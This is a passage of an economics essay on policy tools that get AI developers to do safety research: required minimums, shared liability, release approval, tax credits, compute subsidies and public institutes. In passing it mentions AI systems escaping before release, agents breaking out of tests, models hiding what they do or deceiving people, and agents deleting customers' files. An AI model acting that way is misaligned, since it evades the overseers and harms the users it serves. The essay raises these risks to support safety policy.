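| Case | Best number | Number at a fixed price | Loss from requiring 100 | Loss from the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rises by $1 million a project, value falls by $0.25 million | 84 or 116 | 80 or 120 | $160 million | $10 million |
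| Cost rises by $0.25 million a project, value falls by $1 million | 84 or 116 | 20 or 180 | $160 million | $2.56 billion |

In the second case, the cost of each additional unit of research rises so little that a small error in the price changes the amount of research enormously. The earlier single-developer example with no liability is an extreme version of the first case, because the value of further research doesn't fall at all. Each $1 cut in harm per subscription is worth $50 million across 50 million subscriptions. A regulator that paid the developer $50 million for each $1 cut would get the right amount of research whatever the research cost. If the regulator instead set a minimum level of research using a cost estimate that was half the true cost, the entire gain would be lost.

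For AI, the choice between a price and a required minimum may depend on the time period. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so the cost of additional research probably rises steeply if every developer tries to expand within a year, which favours a price. Over a decade, universities could train more researchers, and costs would rise less steeply. The value of additional research is likely to fall slowly when the research reduces many small harms. It may fall steeply when a certain amount is essential and more adds little, as with the work needed to keep a dangerous model from escaping. A required minimum makes most sense for that kind of research.

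Nobody knows what safety research is worth either, but this alone doesn't favour a price or a floor. Officials who overestimate its value will set the price or the floor too high, and on average the loss is the same. However, a floor looks better when value and cost rise together. If the most dangerous models are also the most expensive to study, a fixed price buys the least research on the models where it matters most.

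Either policy needs something to count. If a price applied to reported projects instead of real reductions in harm, the developer would produce reports.

### How a weak floor can lower safety

A minimum requirement can also change what other companies do. Laufer and colleagues found that placing a weak legal duty on businesses that adapt a general AI model for particular uses can make the final product less safe than having no rule, even though these businesses often know most about those uses. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in which Laufer explains the result, gives the example of a company that builds on a general model to make software for summarising doctors' notes.

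In the simplest version, the developer brings the model to some level of safety, and the medical company then adds more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Suppose that each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the companies split equally, and that adding n points costs a company n² × $10,000. Adding 25 points costs $6.25 million, and adding 50 costs $25 million. The next table applies the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to this case.

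| Rule | Developer adds | Medical company adds | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Medical company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| Product must reach 30 | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| Product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| Product must reach 60 | 5 | 55 | 60 | $29.7 million | 0 |
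| Developer must reach 30 | 30 | 25 | 55 | $18.5 million | $21.25 million |
| Developer must reach 50, product 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

Without a rule, the medical company adds 25 points whatever the developer does, so each point that the developer leaves out makes the product a point less safe and reduces both companies' revenue. With a legal minimum of 40 points, if the developer does nothing, the medical company has to provide all 40 itself or leave the market. It makes $4 million by staying, so it stays, and the developer saves its whole safety budget.

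The same thing happens for any minimum between 37.5 and 50. Below that range, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. Above it, the product is safer than before, but the medical company does most of the work and earns little. The range is wider when the developer receives a larger share of the revenue, so a dominant developer with strong bargaining power may be more likely to cause this problem.

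When both companies have a duty, each can be sure that the other will contribute. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more, because they had previously been spending less than was good for them jointly. A simple promise couldn't have produced this outcome, because once the developer had done its part, the medical company would have earned more by adding only 25 points.

These results depend on several assumptions:

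- The developer moves first and knows how the medical company will respond.
- A point of safety is the same whoever adds it.
- Each company finds its first few points cheap and later ones more expensive.
- Customers pay for safety.
- The law is always enforced, so the medical company can't ignore it.

The first two assumptions cause the backfiring. If only the developer can fix some of the general model's dangers, the medical company can't do that work itself, and a developer that did nothing would lose its customer. The second assumption is therefore most plausible for work such as filtering a chatbot's answers, and least plausible for research into whether a model deceives people.

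Laufer and colleagues also let the companies invest in performance. If costs take a quadratic form like the one in the table, some weak rule will backfire whenever both companies would have invested in both performance and safety without a rule. Backfiring also occurred in their simulations when the companies could renegotiate how to share the revenue. A rule can't backfire if the companies would have done no safety work anyway, because the developer then has none to cut.

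That limits how far the result applies to harm to outsiders. If customers won't pay to prevent an epidemic, no developer will cut its research on epidemics because of a rule on medical software. For harms that customers care about, the result supports putting some of the duty on the developer. In Tsoy's model, though, a modest floor for the developer mostly spares businesses work they would have done themselves. Laufer stresses in Fast Company Middle East that the analysis doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

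### Controlling release instead of research

A regulator could leave research to the developer and decide only whether, and how widely, the developer may release its product. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, compare this approach with taxes when the regulator and the developer disagree about the danger. Both may be honest, but the developer is more optimistic, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic it is.

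Suppose a product is worth $100 to each of 100 million people, and the developer can charge them that much. The government thinks the harm each user causes to others is equally likely to be $50 or $950, with the same figure applying to every user. The average is $500, which is more than the product is worth, so it would be wrong to release it untested. A test on 10 million people would certainly show which figure is right. For a smaller test, the chance of finding out is the square root of its size as a fraction of 10 million. If the test shows that the harm is $50, everyone can have the product. Otherwise, the developer withdraws it.

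A larger test is more likely to give an answer but does more harm. If the test period and the later period count equally, the best test has about 980,000 users and a 31% chance of giving an answer. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the harm is only $50. The table shows what the developer would do under each policy and the government's estimate of the expected gain to society.

| Policy | People in the test | Gain to society |
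|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm afterwards | 10 million | −$1.5 billion |
| Tax equal to expected harm, reset after the test | 3.2 million | $140 million |
| Limit on the test, then approval or withdrawal | 980,000 | $390 million |

Liability fails because the developer thinks it will probably never have to pay. A developer that was 95% sure of this would skip the test and release the product to everyone. The tax works better, since the developer has to pay $500 for each test user whatever it believes. But the developer still runs too large a test, because it expects a favourable result and so overvalues what the test would show.

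The government could correct this with a higher tax on more optimistic developers, but developers would then claim to be pessimistic to pay less. The government can limit the number of users without knowing what the developer believes, because every developer at least as optimistic as the government will use the full allowance. A tax that took all the revenue of any company exceeding the limit would have the same effect, so the important difference is between a limit and a constant tax per user.

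Approval also works when a developer couldn't pay for the harm, a situation that further weakens liability. Guerreiro and colleagues think liability may work better than approval if developers know much more than regulators, both broadly agree on the risks, and courts can trace the harm.

Their answer has changed as they revised the model, so the case for approval without liability is less settled than the 2026 result suggests. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that approval alone was not enough, and that compulsory testing with liability would reach the optimum if tests were cheap. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in a paper of the same title, added that global testing and approval would require large public investment in computing power and expertise.

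Staged release also depends on being able to withdraw the product. If the first release is irreversible, a test has no value in the model, and the regulator should forbid any product whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. A developer that lets people download an AI system can't recall the copies. The model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, so a small test does little damage. That is reasonable for fraud or bad advice, but a single user could start an epidemic, and an AI system could escape before it had any customers.

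Officials need less information to control release than to control research. They have to judge whether a product is safe enough, but they don't need to know which research would make it safer or what that research would cost. The prospect of approval may also lead the developer to do research voluntarily. In the earlier example with $80 of harm per subscription, a sales limit that the regulator set after seeing the research brought surplus close to the optimum.

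Guerreiro and colleagues analyse a developer that has already built its product, so their analysis does not include safety research. An approval rule gives a developer reason to do whatever research will get its next product approved, but little reason to study dangers that the tests don't cover or to produce methods that mainly help other companies. A minimum research requirement could cover such work, provided officials could identify it.

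### Compulsory research in other industries

A Brazilian law passed in 2000 requires electricity generators and transmission companies to spend at least 1% of their net operating revenue on research. The minimum for distributors is somewhat lower. Since 2004 the companies have directly controlled only about 40% of the money, and the rest has gone to a national research fund and the energy ministry.

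The floor created a steady flow of projects. Evaluations, including work published by the government research institute Ipea, have generally found it better at producing academic papers and trained researchers than technology that reached the market. An electricity distributor usually buys its equipment from other companies, so it may have little use for an invention. AI developers use their own research, which makes them better placed to turn it into products. The industry's regulator approved projects in advance until 2008, when it moved to judging them mainly after they had finished. Politicians can redirect a visible research fund to other uses, as they did in 2021 when a new law diverted some of the money to holding down electricity bills.

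Brazil's oil contracts contain a similar clause. Companies must spend 1% of gross revenue from their most productive fields on research, with a large part going to universities and other research institutes. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, owed nearly all of the money at first. In the early 2010s it spent about twice what it owed, so the floor probably changed where it spent more than how much. Universities gained new laboratories as a result. A spending floor for AI safety research with a similar clause could pay for outside research whose benefits a single developer couldn't keep to itself.

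American rules on testing medicines in children both reward research and require it, so the two approaches can be compared. Before these rules, companies often tested drugs only on adults, and doctors had to guess children's doses. Since 1997, companies have been able to earn six more months of protection from competitors by carrying out paediatric studies that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requests. Since 2003, a separate law has required paediatric studies of many new drugs.

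The reward worked, but it was expensive. Sinha, Kesselheim and colleagues found in 2018 that the studies for a typical drug cost about $36 million, while the extra protection brought its maker a net return of about $176 million. Patients and insurers paid for this through six more months of high prices. The reward also depended on a drug's sales to adults rather than how much children needed the information, so companies had the strongest reason to study their best-selling drugs.

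The requirement cost the public less but often went unmet. Hwang and colleagues reported in 2019 that companies had completed only about a third of the paediatric studies required after approval for drugs approved between 2007 and 2014. Comparing the two figures isn't a fair test of the policies, because companies could choose whether to seek the reward and received it only for studies they had carried out. But the FDA did lose most of its bargaining power once a drug was on sale to adults, because the law didn't let it withdraw that approval over a late study on children.

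The same could happen with AI. A developer that promised research in return for permission to release a model would have less reason to finish it quickly once customers relied on the model. A regulator could require the developer to finish the research before a wider release or the next release.

### What AI laws require

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 fixes an amount of safety research. They require plans, tests and reports.

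The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general models to evaluate them, look for weaknesses, reduce serious risks and report incidents. South Korea's AI law requires developers of very large systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. China requires security assessments of many public AI services. A developer may need to do research to meet such duties, unless existing methods are good enough.

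The code of practice that accompanies the EU's law comes closest to setting a minimum level of effort. Companies that sign it agree to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. Signing is voluntary, the code gives no figure for "appropriate", and the resources are for managing risk, which need not include research.

Two US federal bills introduced in 2026 follow the same approach. As Fist and colleagues describe it, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish how they review risks before using a model internally, send the government confidential risk summaries and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would extend reporting to models that a company uses only internally. Both bills would give officials more information about the dangers, which they would need before they could set a sensible minimum level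 of safety research.

California's SB 53 could make a minimum level of safety research enforceable if a developer set one for itself. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI had included its 20% pledge in such a framework, the state might have been able to enforce it. But the law doesn't require a framework to contain such a number, and the penalty gives developers a reason to leave it out.

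## Paying for safety research

A government can lower the cost of safety research and let developers decide how much to do, rather than requiring a set amount. It can offer grants, cheaper computing power or a tax credit, which cuts a company's tax bill by a fraction of what the company spends on the research. It can also pay universities or its own staff to do the research.

### How large a subsidy has to be

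In the single-developer example, a subsidy rate r cuts the developer's research bill from kx²/2 to (1 − r)kx²/2. The developer now stops where (1 − r)kx = θq, which gives

x = θ(A − θD)/(2k(1 − r) − θ²)

Suppose each subscription causes $40 of harm and the developer bears half of it. A 25% subsidy raises x from 0.52 to 0.70, so research reduces that harm by about $7 instead of $5. Total research spending rises from $53 million to $97 million. The state pays $24 million of that, and the developer pays $19 million more than before. Surplus rises by $42 million a year, a little over two-fifths of the gain possible if a regulator set the level of research itself. To raise x to 1.26, the level the regulator would set, the state would have to pay 57% of the cost, or $183 million.

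| Harm per subscription | Share θ | Research, no subsidy | Research, 25% subsidy | Regulator's level | Subsidy needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 100% |
| $40 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 90% |
| $40 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 1.26 | 57% |
| $40 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 33% |
| $80 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 48% |
| $80 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 33% |
| $140 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.04 | None |

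A subsidy strengthens the developer's existing motive to do safety research. When the developer bears only a small share θ of the harm, the subsidy rate needed is close to 1 − θ, so a developer that bears a tenth of the harm needs about 90% of its research costs paid. If θ is zero, no subsidy short of the full cost will lead it to do any research. In the last row, where the developer already does too much research, a 25% subsidy makes society about $5 million a year worse off, because a slightly safer product sells slightly more.

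Officials need different information to set a subsidy than to set a floor. With $40 of harm, the right amount of research hardly depends on θ, but the right subsidy ranges from 33% to 100% depending on θ. If research turned out to cost half or twice as much as officials thought, the right floor would change greatly, but at θ = 0.5 the right subsidy would stay between 56% and 59%. So a subsidy suits a regulator that knows roughly how much of the harm a developer bears but not what research costs.

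Misjudging θ can be expensive. If officials thought the developer bore a tenth of the harm when it bore half, they would offer a 90% subsidy, and the developer would find it profitable to eliminate the harm entirely. The research would cost $3.2 billion, most of it paid by the state, and would prevent at most $2 billion of harm a year.

### Proposals for a tax credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, the most detailed American proposal, calls for a 25% tax credit. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on qualifying research than in the previous year, publish its findings (with security exceptions) and maintain a public policy on how it handles growing risks. The credit would expire after ten years. In March 2025, according to Axios, the group began pressing Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package, reasoning that the party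 had almost no interest in new rules for AI companies. Congress passed the package in July without the credit.

The value of the credit depends on details the proposal leaves open. Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research. The developer could treat a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as tax-exempt income. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, the exemption would save it only $2.1 million, about 5% of what it spent. A subsidy of that size would raise x in the first example from 0.52 to 0.55. A true 25% credit would save the developer $10 million.

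In Haykel's example, the credit also applies to all of the developer's qualifying research, not only the increase. Suppose the developer spent $40 million last year. It gets nothing if it spends the same this year, but $10.25 million if it spends $41 million, so the state pays about ten times the cost of the extra $1 million of research.

Crediting only the increase in spending would cost much less but give developers little incentive, because this year's spending becomes next year's baseline. A developer that permanently raised its research spending by $10 million a year would collect $2.5 million once, or 2.5% of the extra cost over ten years. The general American research credit had a similar defect until Congress changed its baseline in 1989. A fixed baseline, such as average spending in the three years before the law, would avoid both problems, though after a few years of rapid growth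 nearly all of a developer's spending would exceed it.

The duty to publish would spread the benefits of the research, but it also discourages developers from claiming the credit. In the earlier comparison of four equal developers, a safety method was worth 64 to the company that found it if kept secret, and only 16 if published. A 25% credit raises the return on each dollar the company spends on published work by a third, from 16 to about 21, so a developer that could keep its method secret would do better without the credit. Developers would mostly claim it for work they already intended to publish.

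Some of the eight qualifying areas, which include data privacy, fairness and how people work with AI, overlap with ordinary product development. A developer that pays no tax because it makes no profit would gain nothing from the tax credit unless it were refundable or the developer could sell it. Haykel suggests both options.

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel propose a broader scheme. They say AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. They would combine a credit for safety research with tax incentives for customers who buy secure products, and would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety research. Their 2025 draft, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, also included tax penalties that grow as non-compliance continues.

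Taking benefits back when a product fails gives the developer something to lose, which a plain research credit does not. But the developer can lose only the benefits it has received. If a developer had collected $50 million in credits and then caused a $10 billion disaster, taking the credits back would raise θ by half a percentage point.

The incentive for customers may be the more useful part. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10% on the use of AI systems that hold a safety certificate. This would give customers a reason to choose safer systems even when the harm falls entirely on outsiders. In the single-developer example with $40 of harm and θ = 0, suppose a certificate requires the regulator's level of research, which costs $313 million. A customer credit of a little over $6 per subscription would be enough to get the developer to do that research.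 The credit would cost the state about $320 million a year, and surplus would rise from $1.75 billion to $2.13 billion.

Customers' credits also encourage use. With $80 of harm, the same credit would leave almost no surplus, compared with $63 million if the state paid for the research directly. The credits would also reach foreign developers, since any company that wanted the credit for its American customers would have to meet the standard. But they need a safety test that developers can't easily beat, and Arbel concedes that nobody has complete criteria yet. He would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

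Arbel's model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a credit for clinical tests of drugs for rare diseases. Regulators have since approved hundreds of such drugs. He argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they spent the next dollar on. He sees the same problem at OpenAI, which in his account gave its safety team only 1 to 2% of its computing power after pledging 20%. The analogy has two weak points. The act also gave companies seven years of protection from competitors, so the approvals don't show that the credit alone works. And some companies got these benefits by dividing a common disease into rare subtypes; a developer might similarly present ordinary product work as safety research.

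He would also use prestige, for example through a presidential medal for safety research. His main precedent is an American award for quality management that carries no money. One official study put that award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. Companies that compete for such an award probably care more about quality to begin with, so the ratio is weak evidence of how a medal would affect a reluctant developer, though a medal would cost almost nothing.

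### What research credits have bought elsewhere

Companies do more research when they get tax credits for it. A 2019 review by Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, concluded that a 10% fall in the after-tax price of research raises the amount of research by at least 10% in the long run. If the rise is 10%, a dollar of credit adds about a dollar of research, and the company's own spending stays the same.

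Spending responds more strongly to subsidies in the single-developer example, where a 25% subsidy raises it by 82%. At the lower end of the review's range, the same subsidy would raise spending by a third, to $71 million, and reaching the regulator's level would take a subsidy of 83% instead of 57%. The studies in the review mostly cover research that companies do for profit, and a developer may respond differently when the benefits go to strangers.

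#### Relabelling

Part of the measured response is only companies relabelling other spending as research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu studied a Chinese policy that cut corporate tax from 25% to 15% for companies that spent a set share of their sales on research, between 3% and 6% depending on size. Many companies reported spending just above the threshold. Chen and colleagues estimated that relabelled expenses, largely administrative ones, made up about 24% of the research spending those companies reported.

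If AI developers relabelled at the same rate, a 25% credit would cost the state 33 cents for each dollar of genuine safety research. The rate could well be higher, because auditors would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research than to tell a laboratory from a marketing department. Chen and colleagues also found that a threshold works better than a proportional credit when relabelling is common. That supports requiring developers to spend a minimum amount before they can claim anything, though this works badly if they can reach the minimum by changing a few job titles.

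Arbel accepts that the boundary between safety and capability research is hard to draw but doubts that developers would exploit it. He argues that they already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies would be irrational, especially given the risk to their reputations. His argument holds for diversion, but relabelling existing work requires no elaborate scheme. With a 25% subsidy, a developer that calls $100 million of existing work safety research collects $25 million without changing what it does.

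Existing research tax credits are also hard to steer towards public benefit. The Belfer Center's *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development*, a 2021 policy brief by Jake Taylor, points out that research into targeting advertisements better and promoting controversial posts qualifies for the American credit. Companies mostly report their own claims, and some claim credits for costs that a government contract already covers. Taylor would keep the general credit and add one for research staff in fields that public agencies choose. Agencies can check a list of staff more easily than a project's purpose, but the added credit would not cover the chips that AI research staff need.

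#### Higher pay

A subsidy can also raise researchers' pay instead of the amount of research. Most research spending goes on researchers, and training more of them takes years. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that American government spending on research raised scientists' pay significantly, above all in fields close to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might be 30 to 50% too high. Companies that received no public money also had to pay the higher salaries, so they could afford less research. Taylor's brief cites a later Dutch study of a credit for research wages that found a "wage effect of 25%", which seems to mean that about a quarter of the support went into pay.

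Suppose there are a thousand qualified safety researchers, each earning $800,000. A $200 million subsidy could pay for 250 more at that salary. If no more are available, it could instead raise the pay of the existing thousand to $1 million and produce no more research. Higher pay does help persuade capable people to move from other fields, including capability research at the same companies. A subsidy that developers expect to last ten years should therefore buy more research per dollar than an emergency programme, since it gives people time to retrain. Paying for computing power avoids the shortage of people, but only for projects that need more chips.

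### Subsidies without a price on the harm

Economists who study climate policy generally want a price on emissions as well as support for research. Fischer and Newell compared six policies for American electricity in *Environmental and Technology Policies for Climate Mitigation* (2008). For a given cut in emissions, an emissions price cost the least and a research subsidy cost the most. A research subsidy improves future technology but gives nobody a reason to burn less coal today or use existing cleaner plants, so research has to deliver the entire cut. The best combination included a price and a subsidy, because a price alone doesn't reward companies for the benefits their research brings to other companies.

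AI developers can also reduce harm with methods they already have, such as disconnecting test systems from the internet. A research subsidy gives them no reason to use these methods, but liability might.

In the single-developer example, a charge on use also does better than a research subsidy when harm is severe. With $80 of harm and θ = 0, paying for all the research leaves a surplus of $63 million a year, compared with $200 million under the best fixed charge. With $40 of harm, the subsidy does better, because research is still worth its cost but a charge would further reduce a monopolist's sales. Fischer and Newell's electricity companies have no such market power. The case for pricing the harm first is therefore strongest for dangerous systems and weakest for mildly harmful products from a dominant seller.

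*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous, gives subsidies a larger role. Researchers in this model choose between clean and dirty technology, and they prefer whichever is already ahead because it has the larger market. A subsidy can move them to clean technology, and once clean technology overtakes dirty, they stay for commercial reasons. The best policy still includes a carbon tax, but the research subsidy allows the tax to be lower. Both can be temporary if clean technology is a close enough substitute for dirty technology, but otherwise the government has to keep intervening.

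Much AI safety research produces no substitute in that sense. A better method for detecting deception adds to a powerful model rather than replacing it, and customers who don't care about it at first probably won't later. The argument fits better when the research is aimed at a different kind of AI system, one that is safer by design and could one day compete on quality. In that case, a few years of generous support might be enough. For most other safety research, a government should expect to keep paying for as long as developers bear little of the harm.

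### Cheaper computing power

Governments can also make computing power cheaper indirectly, through research tax credits. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* describes a dispute over the American credit, which covers some payments for computers rented for research. Treasury rules require that someone other than the company claiming the credit own and operate the computers. OpenAI wants the rules to cover capacity that a company reserves for its exclusive use in a provider's data centre. That change would make chips cheaper for both safety and capability research.

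Whether cheaper chips would make AI safer depends on what developers do with them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A disaster takes the prize away and imposes a cost on everyone. With P for the computing power spent on performance and S for that spent on safety,

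performance = bP^β

safety = aS^α / performance^τ

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and τ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster.

If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − τβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, as in one of the cases Jensen and colleagues calculate, and safety starts at 9, which gives a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling raises that chance to 91.5% if τ is 0.5, but lowers it to 86.4% if τ is 2, because the higher performance then adds danger faster than the extra safety work can offset it.

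Developers may also change how they split their computing power when its price falls. Jensen and colleagues solved this case numerically and found the same dividing line for identical developers. Cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely if α is larger than τβ, and more likely if it is smaller. They tested the result on many combinations of values but did not prove it.

Nobody knows which side of the threshold AI is on. The evidence that safety improves predictably with scale comes from a few benchmarks from 2021 and 2022, which tested whether chatbots gave harmful answers, not whether agents might break out of a test. If stronger models are also better at hiding what they do, τ is probably large for the dangers that matter most. General support for computing power would then be harmful, and raising its price would lower the risk, in effect by slowing the race.

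#### Helping one developer

A government might instead subsidise only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Rivals can no longer compete, so the developer can spend on safety instead of performance. But this assumes that the prize stays the same however good the winning system is. A developer that also wanted a more powerful system, or wanted it sooner, would keep spending on performance.

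Moderate subsidies are riskier, because a rival that falls slightly behind may cut its safety work to catch up. When safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance rises, it is better to subsidise neither developer, though subsidising the more productive one does less damage than subsidising the weaker one.

Subsidising the less careful developer is sometimes better. If two companies differ in how bad they expect a disaster to be, it is often better to help the less worried one, because it would cut many corners if its rival got the help, and the more worried company would not. Helping the more careful company is better if it believes safety is difficult, its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

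In his summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen does not think price changes alone are a promising way to improve safety. He prefers discounts that depend on what a developer does, such as passing a safety audit. For example, a cloud provider or a state could offer chips at half price to a company that passed. The discount would reward safety even if τ were large, as long as the audit measured the right dangers.

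These results concern companies in a race. The case for giving academics cheap chips is simpler, because academics are not competing to release a product. In June 2026 an American congressional committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to establish the National AI Research Resource permanently in law. The resource has given researchers and students access to computing power and data as a pilot programme since 2024. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, fears that advanced research will otherwise happen only behind closed doors at large companies. But the resource supports AI research in general, and much of that support will therefore go to work unrelated to safety.

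### Public institutes and grants

Governments can also pay for research outside the companies. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025), Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, argued for much more of this funding. He wrote that it needs little public pressure because politicians of every party want to prevent cyberattacks and engineered epidemics. He also thought that so little money had gone into the field that a modest increase would achieve a lot. Public concern about AI has grown since then, but his argument for a modest increase does not depend on public concern.

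The United Kingdom has the largest public institute of this kind. The British science ministry, DSIT, allocated the AI Security Institute £66 million for the year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the following four years (*DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030*, 2025). This money was meant only to maintain the institute's existing work. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spread this over the three years from April 2027, its yearly budget would rise to £100 million.

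Only part of this pays for safety research rather than tests of particular models. The institute also gives grants to outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The project offers up to £1 million for work on keeping AI systems under control. Its funding had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new backers.

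The American equivalent is much smaller. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. At $2 an hour per chip, the full $10 million would rent about 570 chips for a year, with nothing left for staff. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which received $55 million in total for AI research and measurement, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

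Several people in Washington want to spend more on CAISI. NIST's *budget updates and discussion*, a June 2026 presentation, shows a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, while cutting the total for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment he then withdrew. He admitted that nobody could yet tell how much the centre needed. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman also favoured more than $20 million. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

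Other public programmes are of similar size. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 and looks for mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute.

### Independence and access

Public researchers have no product to sell and can publish results that a company would dislike. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint argues that the British institute has no commercial conflict of interest and benefits from its distance from Silicon Valley. Its technical staff of more than a hundred includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut. These recruits know how developers work, though some may hope to return to those companies.

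But the institute depends on developers for access to their newest models. It tested Anthropic's Mythos early under a voluntary arrangement. It has no enforcement powers, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. The institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. These probably make companies more willing to share models, but they limit how much outsiders can learn from the work.

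Some safety research needs little access to developers' systems. Mathematical work does not need a frontier model, and researchers can study downloadable models that trail the best by about four months. Grants to universities can therefore fund much independent work on how models behave and how to look inside them. Grants are much less useful for studying a developer's monitoring or its use of unreleased models, because only the developer can give outsiders access. For that work, public researchers need either a legal right of access or an agreement they can rely on. A government that funds part of a developer's research could make access a condition of the funding.

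The British package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value if they have spare chips, and the lab can spend them only on those companies' products. Accepting this support creates a limited conflict of interest, because the lab will look for biological threats rather than evaluate its donors. The conflict would be more serious if the AI Security Institute accepted similar support, because its opinion of a new model could affect the developer's sales.

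### When public money replaces private effort

If the state pays for safety research and gives the results away, it may replace work that a developer would have paid for. In the single-developer example with $40 of harm and θ = 0.5, the developer already spends $53 million to reduce the harm per subscription by about $5.20.

If the state pursues different ideas from the developer's and reduces the harm by $5, the developer's own contribution rises slightly, to about $5.30, because a safer product sells better and makes more research worth funding. If the state instead works through the same list of projects as the developer, starting with the cheapest, the developer leaves those projects to the state. The total reduction stays at $5.20 until public research alone exceeds that amount, so the first $53 million of public money does not improve safety. Reaching the regulator's level this way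 would cost taxpayers $319 million, compared with $183 million for a subsidy to the developer.

Tsoy found a similar effect for small subsidies to developers, which mostly replace safety work by the developers' business customers. In both cases the saving goes to companies that could have afforded the work.

Evidence from other fields suggests that public research often attracts private money. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* that a 10% increase in government-funded research, driven by defence spending, leads companies in the same industry and country to raise their own research spending by 5 or 6%. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research in Britain brings in £2 of private research, averaged across fields from medicine to space. Companies invest when the state discovers a new material because they can sell products made from it, but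 a method for preventing an AI-assisted epidemic creates no comparable market.

Publicly funded institutes also compete with developers for researchers. An institute that hires fifty safety researchers from a developer doesn't increase the total amount of safety research if the developer would have kept them on the same work and can't replace them. Their research may still be more independent, and they may choose projects with wider benefits.

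Public research is least likely to replace developers' own research where developers do the least of it. If a developer loses nothing from a harm, it does no research on that harm, so public research has nothing to displace. A partial subsidy would not persuade the developer to start. A state with limited funds would therefore do best to pay in full for research on epidemics, slow and untraceable harms, and methods that mainly help other companies. It could leave developers to pay for research on stopping their agents from deleting customers' files.
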